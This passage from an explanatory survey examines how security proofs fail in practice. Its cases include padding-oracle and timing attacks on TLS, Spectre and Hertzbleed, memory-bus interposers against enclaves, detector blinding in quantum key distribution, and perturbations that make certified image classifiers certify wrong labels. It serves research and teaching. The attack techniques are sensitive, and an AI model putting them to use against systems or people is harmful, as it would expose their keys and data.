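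They also wrote that their attacks "do not contradict" the 2011 proof but "relativize" its applicability to practice. Koblitz and Menezes interpret this as an admission that the results don't apply to practice. Their interpretation is fair for the software of the time, since AlFardan and Paterson found every implementation they examined vulnerable to some version of the attack. But the theorem would apply to a library that hid the cause of each failure, and developers could use that condition as a requirement for their code.

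Two years before the attack, the scope sentence had named the exact property that failed, and the theorem needed no correction after it. Cryptographers noticed such qualifications. Bristol Crypto's *A long answer to the simple question, "Is TLS provably secure?"* (2012) describes a talk in which Shrimpton answered yes, with three caveats, the first of which was the choice of model.

However, the text just before the scope sentence made the condition look satisfied by saying that the TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards required errors to be uniform in both timing and the message returned. A reader could reasonably conclude that any software that followed the standard was covered, even though the standard's own advice left a timing difference and acknowledged it. The scope sentence also didn't specify how small a difference would have to be or how to test for one. Pironti and colleagues independently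 found effectively the same difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. Everyone who mentioned the problem before 2013 seems to have relied on the same untested guess about its size.

### Repairs, and the end of CBC in TLS

Random delays do not solve the problem, because an attacker can average them out with more measurements. In *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (ImperialViolet, 2013), the software engineer Adam Langley called instead for code whose running time does not depend on the padding.

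This proved hard to write. OpenSSL's developers rewrote their padding check in this style, but one version stopped checking that a message was long enough to contain both a tag and padding. This omission allowed a new padding attack until they fixed it in 2016. In *Lucky Microseconds*, Albrecht and Paterson (2016) attacked Amazon's new TLS library s2n, although its developers had included both protection against the 2013 attack and random delays. A security notice from Trusted Firmware, which maintains another TLS library, describes a later variant in which an attacker on the same machine timed the tag computation by watching the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

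The alternative was to change the protocol so that there was less to hide. An IETF extension lets the two sides encrypt first and compute the tag over the ciphertext, so that the receiver can reject a forgery before looking at any padding. TLS 1.3, first published in 2018, dropped CBC altogether. The current edition, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), permits only ciphers that combine encryption and authentication in a single algorithm, and forbids falling back to TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Koblitz and Menezes write that TLS 1.3 mandates one such cipher mode, Galois Counter Mode, but the standard allows others. Paterson and colleagues had already proved the old construction secure in a 2011 paper, where they also recommended abandoning it.

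### Constant-time code

Langley wanted what is called constant-time code. When such a program checks a 16-byte tag, it compares all 16 bytes every time. A program that checks one byte at a time and stops at the first mistake takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right, so an attacker who can measure the difference can find a valid tag in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Cryptographers had proved that access to a tag checker does not help a forger, but their theorem assumes that the checker returns only yes or no.

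The general rule is that secrets must not affect which branch a program takes, which memory addresses it uses, or the inputs to instructions whose duration varies, such as division on many processors. Let L(p, s) be the list of these events when the program runs on public data p and secret data s. The program is constant-time if

L(p, s) = L(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

A constant-time program can still take longer for a longer message, since the length is public.

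In *Verifiable Side-Channel Security of Cryptographic Implementations* (2016), Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues proved this property for an implementation of the old TLS construction. They combined proofs that the scheme is secure, that the program computes it correctly, and that the resulting machine code reveals nothing secret through L. This in effect established the condition that the 2011 paper had assumed, at least for a processor whose timing depends only on L.

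That last assumption belongs under H, the assumptions about the setting. The instruction manual doesn't guarantee it, because the manual specifies what each instruction computes but usually not everything that affects how long it takes. Researchers showed in 2018 and 2022 that the assumption was false for common processors, for quite different reasons.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition it has not yet computed, it guesses the outcome and continues. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it loaded stays in the cache, where an attacker can detect it by timing later memory accesses. An attacker who can influence the guesses may get the processor to briefly run code on inputs that the program's checks would have excluded, and so to load from an address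 that depends on a secret. The list L contains only the steps that the program officially takes, so a proof about L does not cover speculative loads.

Modern processors lower their clock frequency when they use too much power, and power use depends slightly on the data they handle. Two runs can therefore take the same number of clock cycles but different amounts of time. *Hertzbleed* (2022), by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, used this to extract complete keys from two constant-time implementations of the encryption scheme SIKE, in 36 and 89 hours, without relying on speculative execution. The practical damage was small, because other researchers broke SIKE mathematically a few weeks later. But the attack showed that a remote attacker could use a clock to detect differences in power use, which normally can't be measured without access to the device.

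### Proofs that include speculation

Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, put the processor's guesses into the definition. They let the attacker choose a sequence d of guesses and other scheduling decisions, and record what the processor does on wrong paths as well as right ones. A program is speculatively constant-time if

L(p, s, d) = L(p, s′, d) for all p, s, s′ and d.

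The attacker in this model is stronger than any real one because it controls every prediction the processor makes. With this assumption, the proof does not need a description of how a particular processor makes its predictions.

Programs can meet the stricter definition with little loss of speed. In *Typing High-Speed Cryptography against Spectre v1* (2023), Shivakumar, Barthe and colleagues protected a library of cryptographic code against the branch-guessing form of Spectre. This slowed Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, by less than 1%.

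*Protecting Cryptographic Code Against Spectre-RSB* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) extended the protection to the other known forms of Spectre, including one in which the processor wrongly guesses where a function will return. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, published the same year by several of the same researchers, showed that a compiler can turn a source program that satisfies the definition into machine code that doesn't. The researchers found examples with the widely used compiler GCC and with Jasmin, a compiler built for verified cryptography. They then proved that a simplified compiler preserves the property, and corrected Jasmin's checker.

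Processors have since changed in ways that these definitions did not anticipate. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extracted keys from constant-time programs on Apple computers whose processors detect data that resembles a memory address and load whatever is stored there. *FLOP* (Kim, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) showed that newer Apple processors also predict the values of data they have not yet loaded. A model that lets the attacker choose only the outcomes of branches covers neither attack. Adding more kinds of speculation to the model does not help against Hertzbleed, because that leak comes from the clock frequency.

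*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more general approach, which is to write the assumption down as a contract between hardware and software. The contract lists everything the processor may reveal. Programmers prove that their code is safe under the contract, and hardware designers have to show that the processor reveals nothing else. For existing chips, whose designs are secret, Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues built *Revizor* (2022), a tool that runs random programs and looks for violations. Such tests can show that a chip violates its contract, but cannot prove that it complies. Nobody had such a test for the TLS assumption in 2011.

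### Proofs that tolerate some leakage

Leakage-resilient cryptography assumes a limit on how much side channels reveal in total, so it doesn't need to list them. In addition to the usual powers, the attacker may choose almost any function f with an output of at most λ bits and receive f(k), where k is the secret key. If a scheme is proven secure when λ is half the length of the key, the proof covers every side channel that stays within this limit, including undiscovered ones. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Dziembowski and Pietrzak, 2008) sets the limit separately for each step of a cipher that keeps replacing its key, so the total leakage over the cipher's lifetime can be much larger than the limit for one step.

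Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can know whether a real attack stays within the limit. This depends on how the manufacturer built the device, how close the attacker can get and how the rest of the system works, none of which is part of the protocol. They add that leakage-resilient schemes tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes practical countermeasures harder to add. They think the search for a formal model that covers side-channel attacks is hopeless, and that engineers must use ad hoc countermeasures. They acknowledge that these have problems too. For example, dummy operations can disguise a key from someone who measures time or power, but an attacker who can cause errors in the device can identify the dummies, because an error in one does not change the result.

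Standaert, Pereira and Yu had already accepted part of this criticism in *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions* (2013). They agreed that hardware engineers would find it hard to guarantee a limit on leakage in bits, because a single power measurement can contain thousands of numbers, far more data than the key itself. They proposed assuming instead that someone who does not know the key could produce fake measurements indistinguishable from real ones. If so, the real measurements give the attacker nothing useful. They argued that a laboratory can test this assumption, unlike a limit in bits, by trying to tell fake measurements from real ones.

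A year later, in *Simulatable Leakage* (2014), Longo, Martin and colleagues distinguished the proposed fakes from real measurements on several devices. They also found that their own improved versions came with serious caveats. The episode partly supports both sides, because the replacement assumption failed for the method its inventors had suggested, but it failed in a test rather than in an attack on a product.

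Another reply comes from work on masking, a countermeasure that engineers already used. A masked device splits each secret into d random shares and computes on them separately, so an attacker has to combine measurements of all the shares. In *Unifying Leakage Models*, Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014) proved that if every measurement contains enough random noise, the attacker's chance of success falls exponentially as d grows. This undercuts the claim that ad hoc measures are the only option, because engineers can measure the noise on a finished device.

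The proof also assumes that the shares leak independently, which real processors can violate. When a processor overwrites one share with another, its power use may depend on both at once. Balasch, Gierlichs and colleagues found in *On the Cost of Lazy Engineering for Masked Software Implementations* (2014) that such effects can halve the protection expected from masking. A designer can compensate by using roughly twice as many shares, which slows the device. The noise figure also depends on the laboratory's instruments, so an attacker with better ones may face less noise than the theorem requires.

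## Attackers who reach the hardware and software beneath the proof

A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A verification's trusted base is everything it relies on without checking. "Trusted" means only that a fault there could make the guarantee worthless, not that anyone has found it trustworthy. An attacker who can reach the trusted base doesn't need a flaw in the verified code to break the guarantee.

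### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system that keeps programs apart, has one of the best-documented trusted bases. Its central proof compares the C code with a specification, a more abstract description of what each call to the kernel should do. The proof establishes that the code never does anything the specification forbids:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

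As the seL4 project's overview notes, this also rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows.

Secrecy takes more work to prove. If the specification allows a call to return either 0 or 1, code that returns one bit of another program's password satisfies it. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove visible choices of this kind from the specification before they could write their information-flow proof.

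An early account of the verification, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct. The project has since removed the compiler from the list for some processor types, where an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list, which includes the following:

| Part of the trusted base | What the proofs assume |
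|---|---|
| Assembly code | about 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a consistent initial state |
| Hardware | it works as modelled, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Devices with direct access to memory | there are none, or they do not misbehave |
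| Information channels (secrecy proof only) | the model includes every channel through which a secret could leak |

The developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The secrecy proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, which Spectre used.

Many network cards and disk controllers write to memory directly, without going through the processor, so a faulty driver for one of them could overwrite the seL4 kernel. The proof assumes that this doesn't happen, so it applies to a product built with seL4 only if the builder makes sure those drivers are verified too.

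Attackers can sometimes break the hardware assumption with software alone. Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program alter memory that the kernel has forbidden it to access.

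The seL4 developers argue that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because a complete list of them reduces what people have to examine from many thousands of lines of code to a few small pieces. This argument is good for the boot code, which they have reviewed by hand and verified in an earlier version, but weaker for the hardware, whose design they mostly cannot inspect. Böhme points out that to recover the secrecy guarantee, the project would have to formally define every way a processor's optimisations can depend on a secret, including optimisations that nobody has invented yet.

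### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues measured how often such assumptions fail in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

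| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the real program used a type of network connection that can, and a duplicate could leave the stored data inconsistent. One of IronFleet's specifications was too weak to ensure that the system carried out each request exactly once. Bugs in the verification tools were perhaps the most alarming, since a crash in the prover could lead the surrounding software to report that an incorrect program had passed.

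The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked, since these protocols are hard to get right. The other bugs were concentrated in a small part of the trusted base, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The researchers built a tool to test those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. All three systems were research prototypes, however, so ordinary use would probably have exposed some of these bugs.

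Tests of compilers gave a similar result. CompCert is a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Its proof guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it along with ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

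"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some programs, including, at first, the formally verified compiler CompCert. CompCert's errors came from its front end, which reads the source text and which the proof did not then cover. About six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no errors in its optimising stages, where the other compilers had many. After the errors were reported, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

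CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also contained a mistake. Some PowerPC instructions contain a signed 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the verified compiler could generate instructions that do not exist. The damage was slight because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.

The pattern has continued with software that AI systems write and verify. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays the results of a test that ran such a program 105 million times. The tester, who relied heavily on Claude, found no memory errors in the application's own code but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every program written in the Lean language depends on.

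Users can easily lose sight of where verification stops. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, its product for producing short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. "Chips" here are sets of equations that describe a processor's instructions. Gunton later had to explain, in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026), that the work established strong properties for certain parts of the system. A more bitter dispute arose over the cryptographic libraries of Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) accompanies a report of five vulnerabilities and a paper called *Verification Theatre*. Cryspen's critics say the company accused them of bad faith. Cryspen also published a long reply on the strengths and limits of formal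 verification.

### Chips that encrypt memory against the machine's owner

A company that rents a server in the cloud normally has to trust the server's owner, who can read everything on it. Confidential-computing chips are meant to remove the need for that trust. The processor encrypts a protected program's data before writing it to memory, so the owner's operating system cannot read it. The processor also provides an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running on what kind of chip, which the customer can check before sending secrets. Intel sells this technology as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP. No theorem covers these products as a whole, but any verified program that runs inside them inherits their threat model.

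In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, the cheapest of the three. The second is WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends WireTap to newer machines.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
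|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | under €50 | under $1,000 | under $1,000 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Result | extracts sensitive data from protected cloud servers | extracts the key that signs SGX attestations | extracts attestation keys from Intel machines and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

All three attacks need physical access to the server. According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also needs control of the operating system's kernel and takes three minutes. These conditions would stop most outsiders, but the machine's owner meets both.

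WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext:

c = E(k, address, value).

Memory encryption that always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext fails the game that defines secure encryption. An attacker who can request encryptions at that address can encrypt both candidate messages and see which result matches the target. On a real server, an observer with an interposer on the memory bus who knows some of the values a program handles can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts and recognise them later. This works even against constant-time code, because the interposer also sees the encrypted contents of memory. Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL.

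Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. The server version covers a terabyte but lacks some of that protection. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

Someone who steals an attestation key from one machine can sign a statement that any computer is a genuine protected one, even one with no protection. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a remote customer would have had no warning. They also ran GPU workloads without protection while presenting a valid Nvidia attestation from another computer.

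AMD and Intel do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope.

Chuang and colleagues reply that this scope doesn't fit how people use the chips. The manufacturers designed the chips for data centres whose operators keep the hardware physically secure, but many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it presents a valid attestation. The researchers extracted the master key of one such network, Secret, whose currency had a market value of $57 million. They also showed how an operator in BuilderNet,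 part of the Ethereum blockchain, could profit from seeing other people's transactions early.

Intel's own description of TDX partly supports them. An Intel white paper presents TDX as a way to exclude the "operators of the cloud platform" from the trusted base and to protect against "many hardware-based attacks". Both phrases are defensible, since "many" does not mean all, but a customer could easily conclude that TDX protects against an operator who opens the server. Leaving that attack out of the threat model is reasonable for a large cloud company with guards and access logs, but it makes little sense for a network of anonymous machines, where the likely attacker is the operator, who can open the hardware.

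Cost estimates had made excluding physical attacks look safer than it was. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used physical access to learn which addresses a protected program was reading (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Their equipment was quoted at about $170,000, and some networks argued that only a specialised laboratory could mount such attacks. Chuang and colleagues later built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Several networks have since started to check where a machine is, or to accept only machines known to be in secure locations, which means trusting the owner of the data centre again.

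### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by sending light. Its security does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. In the oldest protocol, which Bennett and Brassard published in 1984, Alice encodes each bit in a single photon, using one of two settings chosen at random. Bob measures the photon using a setting he also picks at random. If the settings match, he gets Alice's bit, and otherwise his result is random. They then publicly announce their settings, but not the bits, and keep only the results for which the settings matched.

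An eavesdropper, Eve, cannot copy an unknown photon. If she measures it and sends Bob a replacement, she picks the wrong setting half the time, and Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time. This causes errors in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the bits they keep. Alice and Bob estimate the error rate e by comparing a sample. A standard proof by Shor and Preskill shows that they can distil secret bits at a rate of

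r = 1 − 2h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

for each bit they keep. The rate falls to zero when e is about 11%, so they would notice Eve's interference and stop.

The proof assumes that Bob's detectors respond to single photons as the theory describes. *Hacking Commercial Quantum Cryptography Systems by Tailored Bright Illumination* (2010), by Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues, showed that two commercial systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies, could violate this assumption. Strong light "blinds" the detectors, which then respond only to pulses above a certain brightness, not to single photons. Eve can measure Alice's photons and send Bob pulses that his detectors register only if his setting matches hers. When the settings differ, the light divides between two detectors and triggers neither.

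The missing detections look to Bob like photons lost in the fibre, which is normal. Whenever he registers a detection, he has used Eve's setting and obtained Eve's bit. After Alice and Bob discard the results where their settings differed, all three have the same key. The error rate is zero, so the formula gives r = 1, the value for a perfectly secret key, although Eve knows every bit.

Researchers at Toshiba replied that properly configured detectors would have resisted the attack. ID Quantique, which had heard about the attack before publication, developed a countermeasure that varies the detectors' sensitivity at random and checks whether the number of detections changes as expected. Huang, Sajeed and colleagues later tested an implementation of it and defeated it with a modified attack. They concluded in 2016 that the countermeasure relied on an unrealistic assumption.

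Theorists preferred protocols whose security doesn't depend on trusting the detectors. In measurement-device-independent protocols, which Lo, Curty and Qi proposed in 2012, Alice and Bob both send light to a station in the middle. Eve may operate this station, so she gains nothing by blinding its detectors. But Alice and Bob still have to trust their own light sources.

Fully device-independent protocols drop that assumption too. Alice and Bob share pairs of entangled particles, and each measures with one of two settings, a or a′ for Alice and b or b′ for Bob. The results are +1 or −1. If E(a, b) is the average product of their results for settings a and b, they compute

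S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′).

Devices that follow instructions prepared in advance cannot exceed S = 2, while quantum devices can reach 2√2 (about 2.83). A value well above 2 therefore shows that nobody could have known all the results beforehand, no matter who built the devices. Alice and Bob can use the measured value of S to derive a secret key without knowing how the devices work.

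The main drawbacks are low speed and short distance. Alice and Bob can't ignore missing detections here, because Eve could arrange for inconvenient results to go missing, as she does with blinded detectors. The experiment therefore needs either very efficient detectors or a signal that confirms each entangled pair before the measurement. Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues used the second method in *Experimental Quantum Key Distribution Certified by Bell's Theorem* (2022), with two trapped ions about two metres apart. In roughly eight hours they generated 1.5 million pairs and obtained about 96,000 secret bits, or around three bits a second. In the same year, Zhang, van Leent and colleagues used atoms in buildings 400 metres apart. Their measurements were good enough in principle to produce a key, but they made too few to extract one.

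Even these protocols assume that Alice's and Bob's laboratories don't leak information, that their settings are chosen at random, and that the ordinary computers processing the results are trustworthy. Barrett, Colbeck and Kent pointed out in *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (2013) that a dishonest manufacturer could also build a device that stores one day's key and leaks it the next day through the results Alice and Bob announce publicly. The simplest defence is to use each device only once, which would be prohibitively expensive.

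### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

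The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems of the form

for every input x smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally,

which means without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. No amount of testing could establish this, because even inputs of 100 bytes have 256¹⁰⁰ possible values. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports, and a small checking program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, verified them. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

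The theorems concern compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They assume that each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux, and contains all the library code it needs. These conditions are unusually concrete, and a user can check most of them without understanding the proof. For example, the theorems do not cover an application that accepts 100-megabyte files, or one that calls the library from several threads at once. The proven property is also limited, because a program can exit normally after computing a wrong answer or leaking a secret.

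Most users also do not meet the condition on the processor. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that people mostly run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and with glibc, a different version of the standard C library. The bug fixes still help those users, but the theorems do not apply to the machine code their computers run.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing this gap, a proof about a complete program on an x86 processor with glibc. The standard library makes such a proof much harder. Its string comparison routine has 316 instructions in the version the proof had to cover, while the RISC-V equivalent has 14. The proof assumes one specific model of processor and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before reaching its own code.

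## How a neural network's robustness is certified, and how certified classifiers were fooled

Nobody can define a picture of a swan in terms of pixel values, so nobody can write a specification like seL4's for a neural network that recognises swans. A robustness certificate therefore proves only that the network's answer stays the same for every picture close to a given one.

Many networks lack even this property. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one kind of certificate, dates the discovery to 2013 and 2014, when two groups independently found that changes too small to see can make a classifier give a different label. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. They proposed defences, adaptive attacks defeated many of them, and certificates were an attempt to end this cycle.

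### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used method is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its standard form. They treat an image x as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and add random noise to each value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The original network f labels many noisy copies, and the smoothed classifier g returns the label that wins the vote:

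g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(x + noise) = c] is largest.

The certificate is about g, not f. To compute it, a program first labels a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, and takes the most common label as its candidate. It then labels a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and counts how many get that label. The share in this batch could be higher than the true probability by luck, so the program uses the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to find a cautious lower bound p. If the true probability were below p, a count this high would occur with a probability of less than α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. If p is above one half, the program certifies the label within the radius

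R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

and otherwise it abstains. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The radius is in ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The formula comes from working out the most damage that a change δ of length ‖δ‖ could do. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a label that won most of the old cloud must keep part of the new one. In the worst case, the copies with a different label all lie on the side towards which the cloud is moving. Even then, the winning label keeps a share of at least

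Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote share alone can't justify a larger radius, because some network with the same votes would change its answer just beyond R.

If σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, then p = 0.99 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. At worst, a change of length 1 could reduce the winning share from 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 could produce a tie.

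A distance of 1.16 is small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over the image changes each value by 1.16/√150,528 = 0.003, which is less than one grey level on the usual scale of 255. The noise in each value is typically more than a hundred times larger, so developers have to train the network on noisy images before it can recognise anything in them.

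The number of copies limits the radius, however robust the classifier really is. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound p is α^(1/n), which is always below 1. With α = 0.1%, the largest possible radii are:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

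In 2019, certifying one photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. Using a million copies would have taken 18 minutes and raised the limit by only 0.26. Adding more noise raises the limit faster, but it also hides details the network needs.

Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show this trade-off. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius, was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The classifier that did best at radius 3 labelled only 44% of images correctly when nobody attacked it, compared with 67% for the one that did best at radius 0.5.

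The theorem applies to the exact vote, which a working system can only estimate by sampling. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, and their system abstained if the sampled vote was too close. They point out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the winning label but can push the vote close to a tie, so that the system often abstains. A safety filter built this way therefore needs a rule for handling inputs on which it abstains.

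### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input value, such as 0.50 ± 0.03, and calculates the range of possible outputs for every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b and both inputs can vary by 0.03, its output can vary by up to 0.09. The winning label is certified if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score for any other label. This certificate involves no sampling and usually covers an ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The method ignores how values depend on each other, so its ranges can be too wide. If a and b are copies of the same number, a − b is always zero, but the method would allow it to vary by 0.06. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, so developers have to train networks specially to keep the ranges narrow. Exact methods avoid it, but the problem they solve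 is NP-complete for common networks, and solvers become too slow for large ones.

A Lipschitz certificate uses a single number for the whole network. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, changing the input by a distance r changes the output scores by at most Lr. The certified radius in ℓ2 distance is

(winning score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a distance could together multiply it by 1,024, which would make the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small image. In an ordinary network, the winning label led by 10.2 points but lost its lead within a distance of 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 certified the label out to 0.24. A Lipschitz certificate requires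 running the network once, while smoothing requires running it 100,000 times.

Lipschitz networks have grown quickly. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes versions with a billion parameters that beat earlier Lipschitz networks' certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% at radius 1. But language models are transformers, which are built around attention layers, and standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks. Smoothing needs only the network's answers, so developers can also use it with transformers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing still scales better to large models and datasets than verification methods do, and gives higher certified accuracy.

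### Certified mistakes

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made images that certified classifiers mislabelled but still certified. They exploited the difference between mathematical distance and what people notice. Brightening a whole 224 × 224 photograph by ten grey levels is a mild change, but its ℓ2 length is 15, thirteen times the radius in the example above. They searched for changes of roughly this type, without limiting their ℓ2 length. These changes vary smoothly across the image, preserve its overall colour and affect red, green and blue alike. They also looked for images whose noisy copies nearly all received the same wrong label, since this produces a large certified radius.

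The search nearly always succeeded. Among images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, one version of the attack always found an example, and a more restricted version did so 98.5% of the time. In one case, the classifier identified a black swan as a hook and issued a large certified radius. The average radii were as follows, where CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories:

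| Images | Noise σ | Average radius, ordinary images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images received larger certified radii on average than natural ones. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. The researchers tried only ten of the possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so trying more might have produced larger radii. Even where the radii were smaller, the attacked images received certificates for wrong labels.

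Bound propagation did no better when Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a leading method of this kind, to resist changes of up to 8 grey levels per value. About 33% of attacked images were certified with a wrong label, more than the roughly 28% of ordinary images that were certified with the right one.

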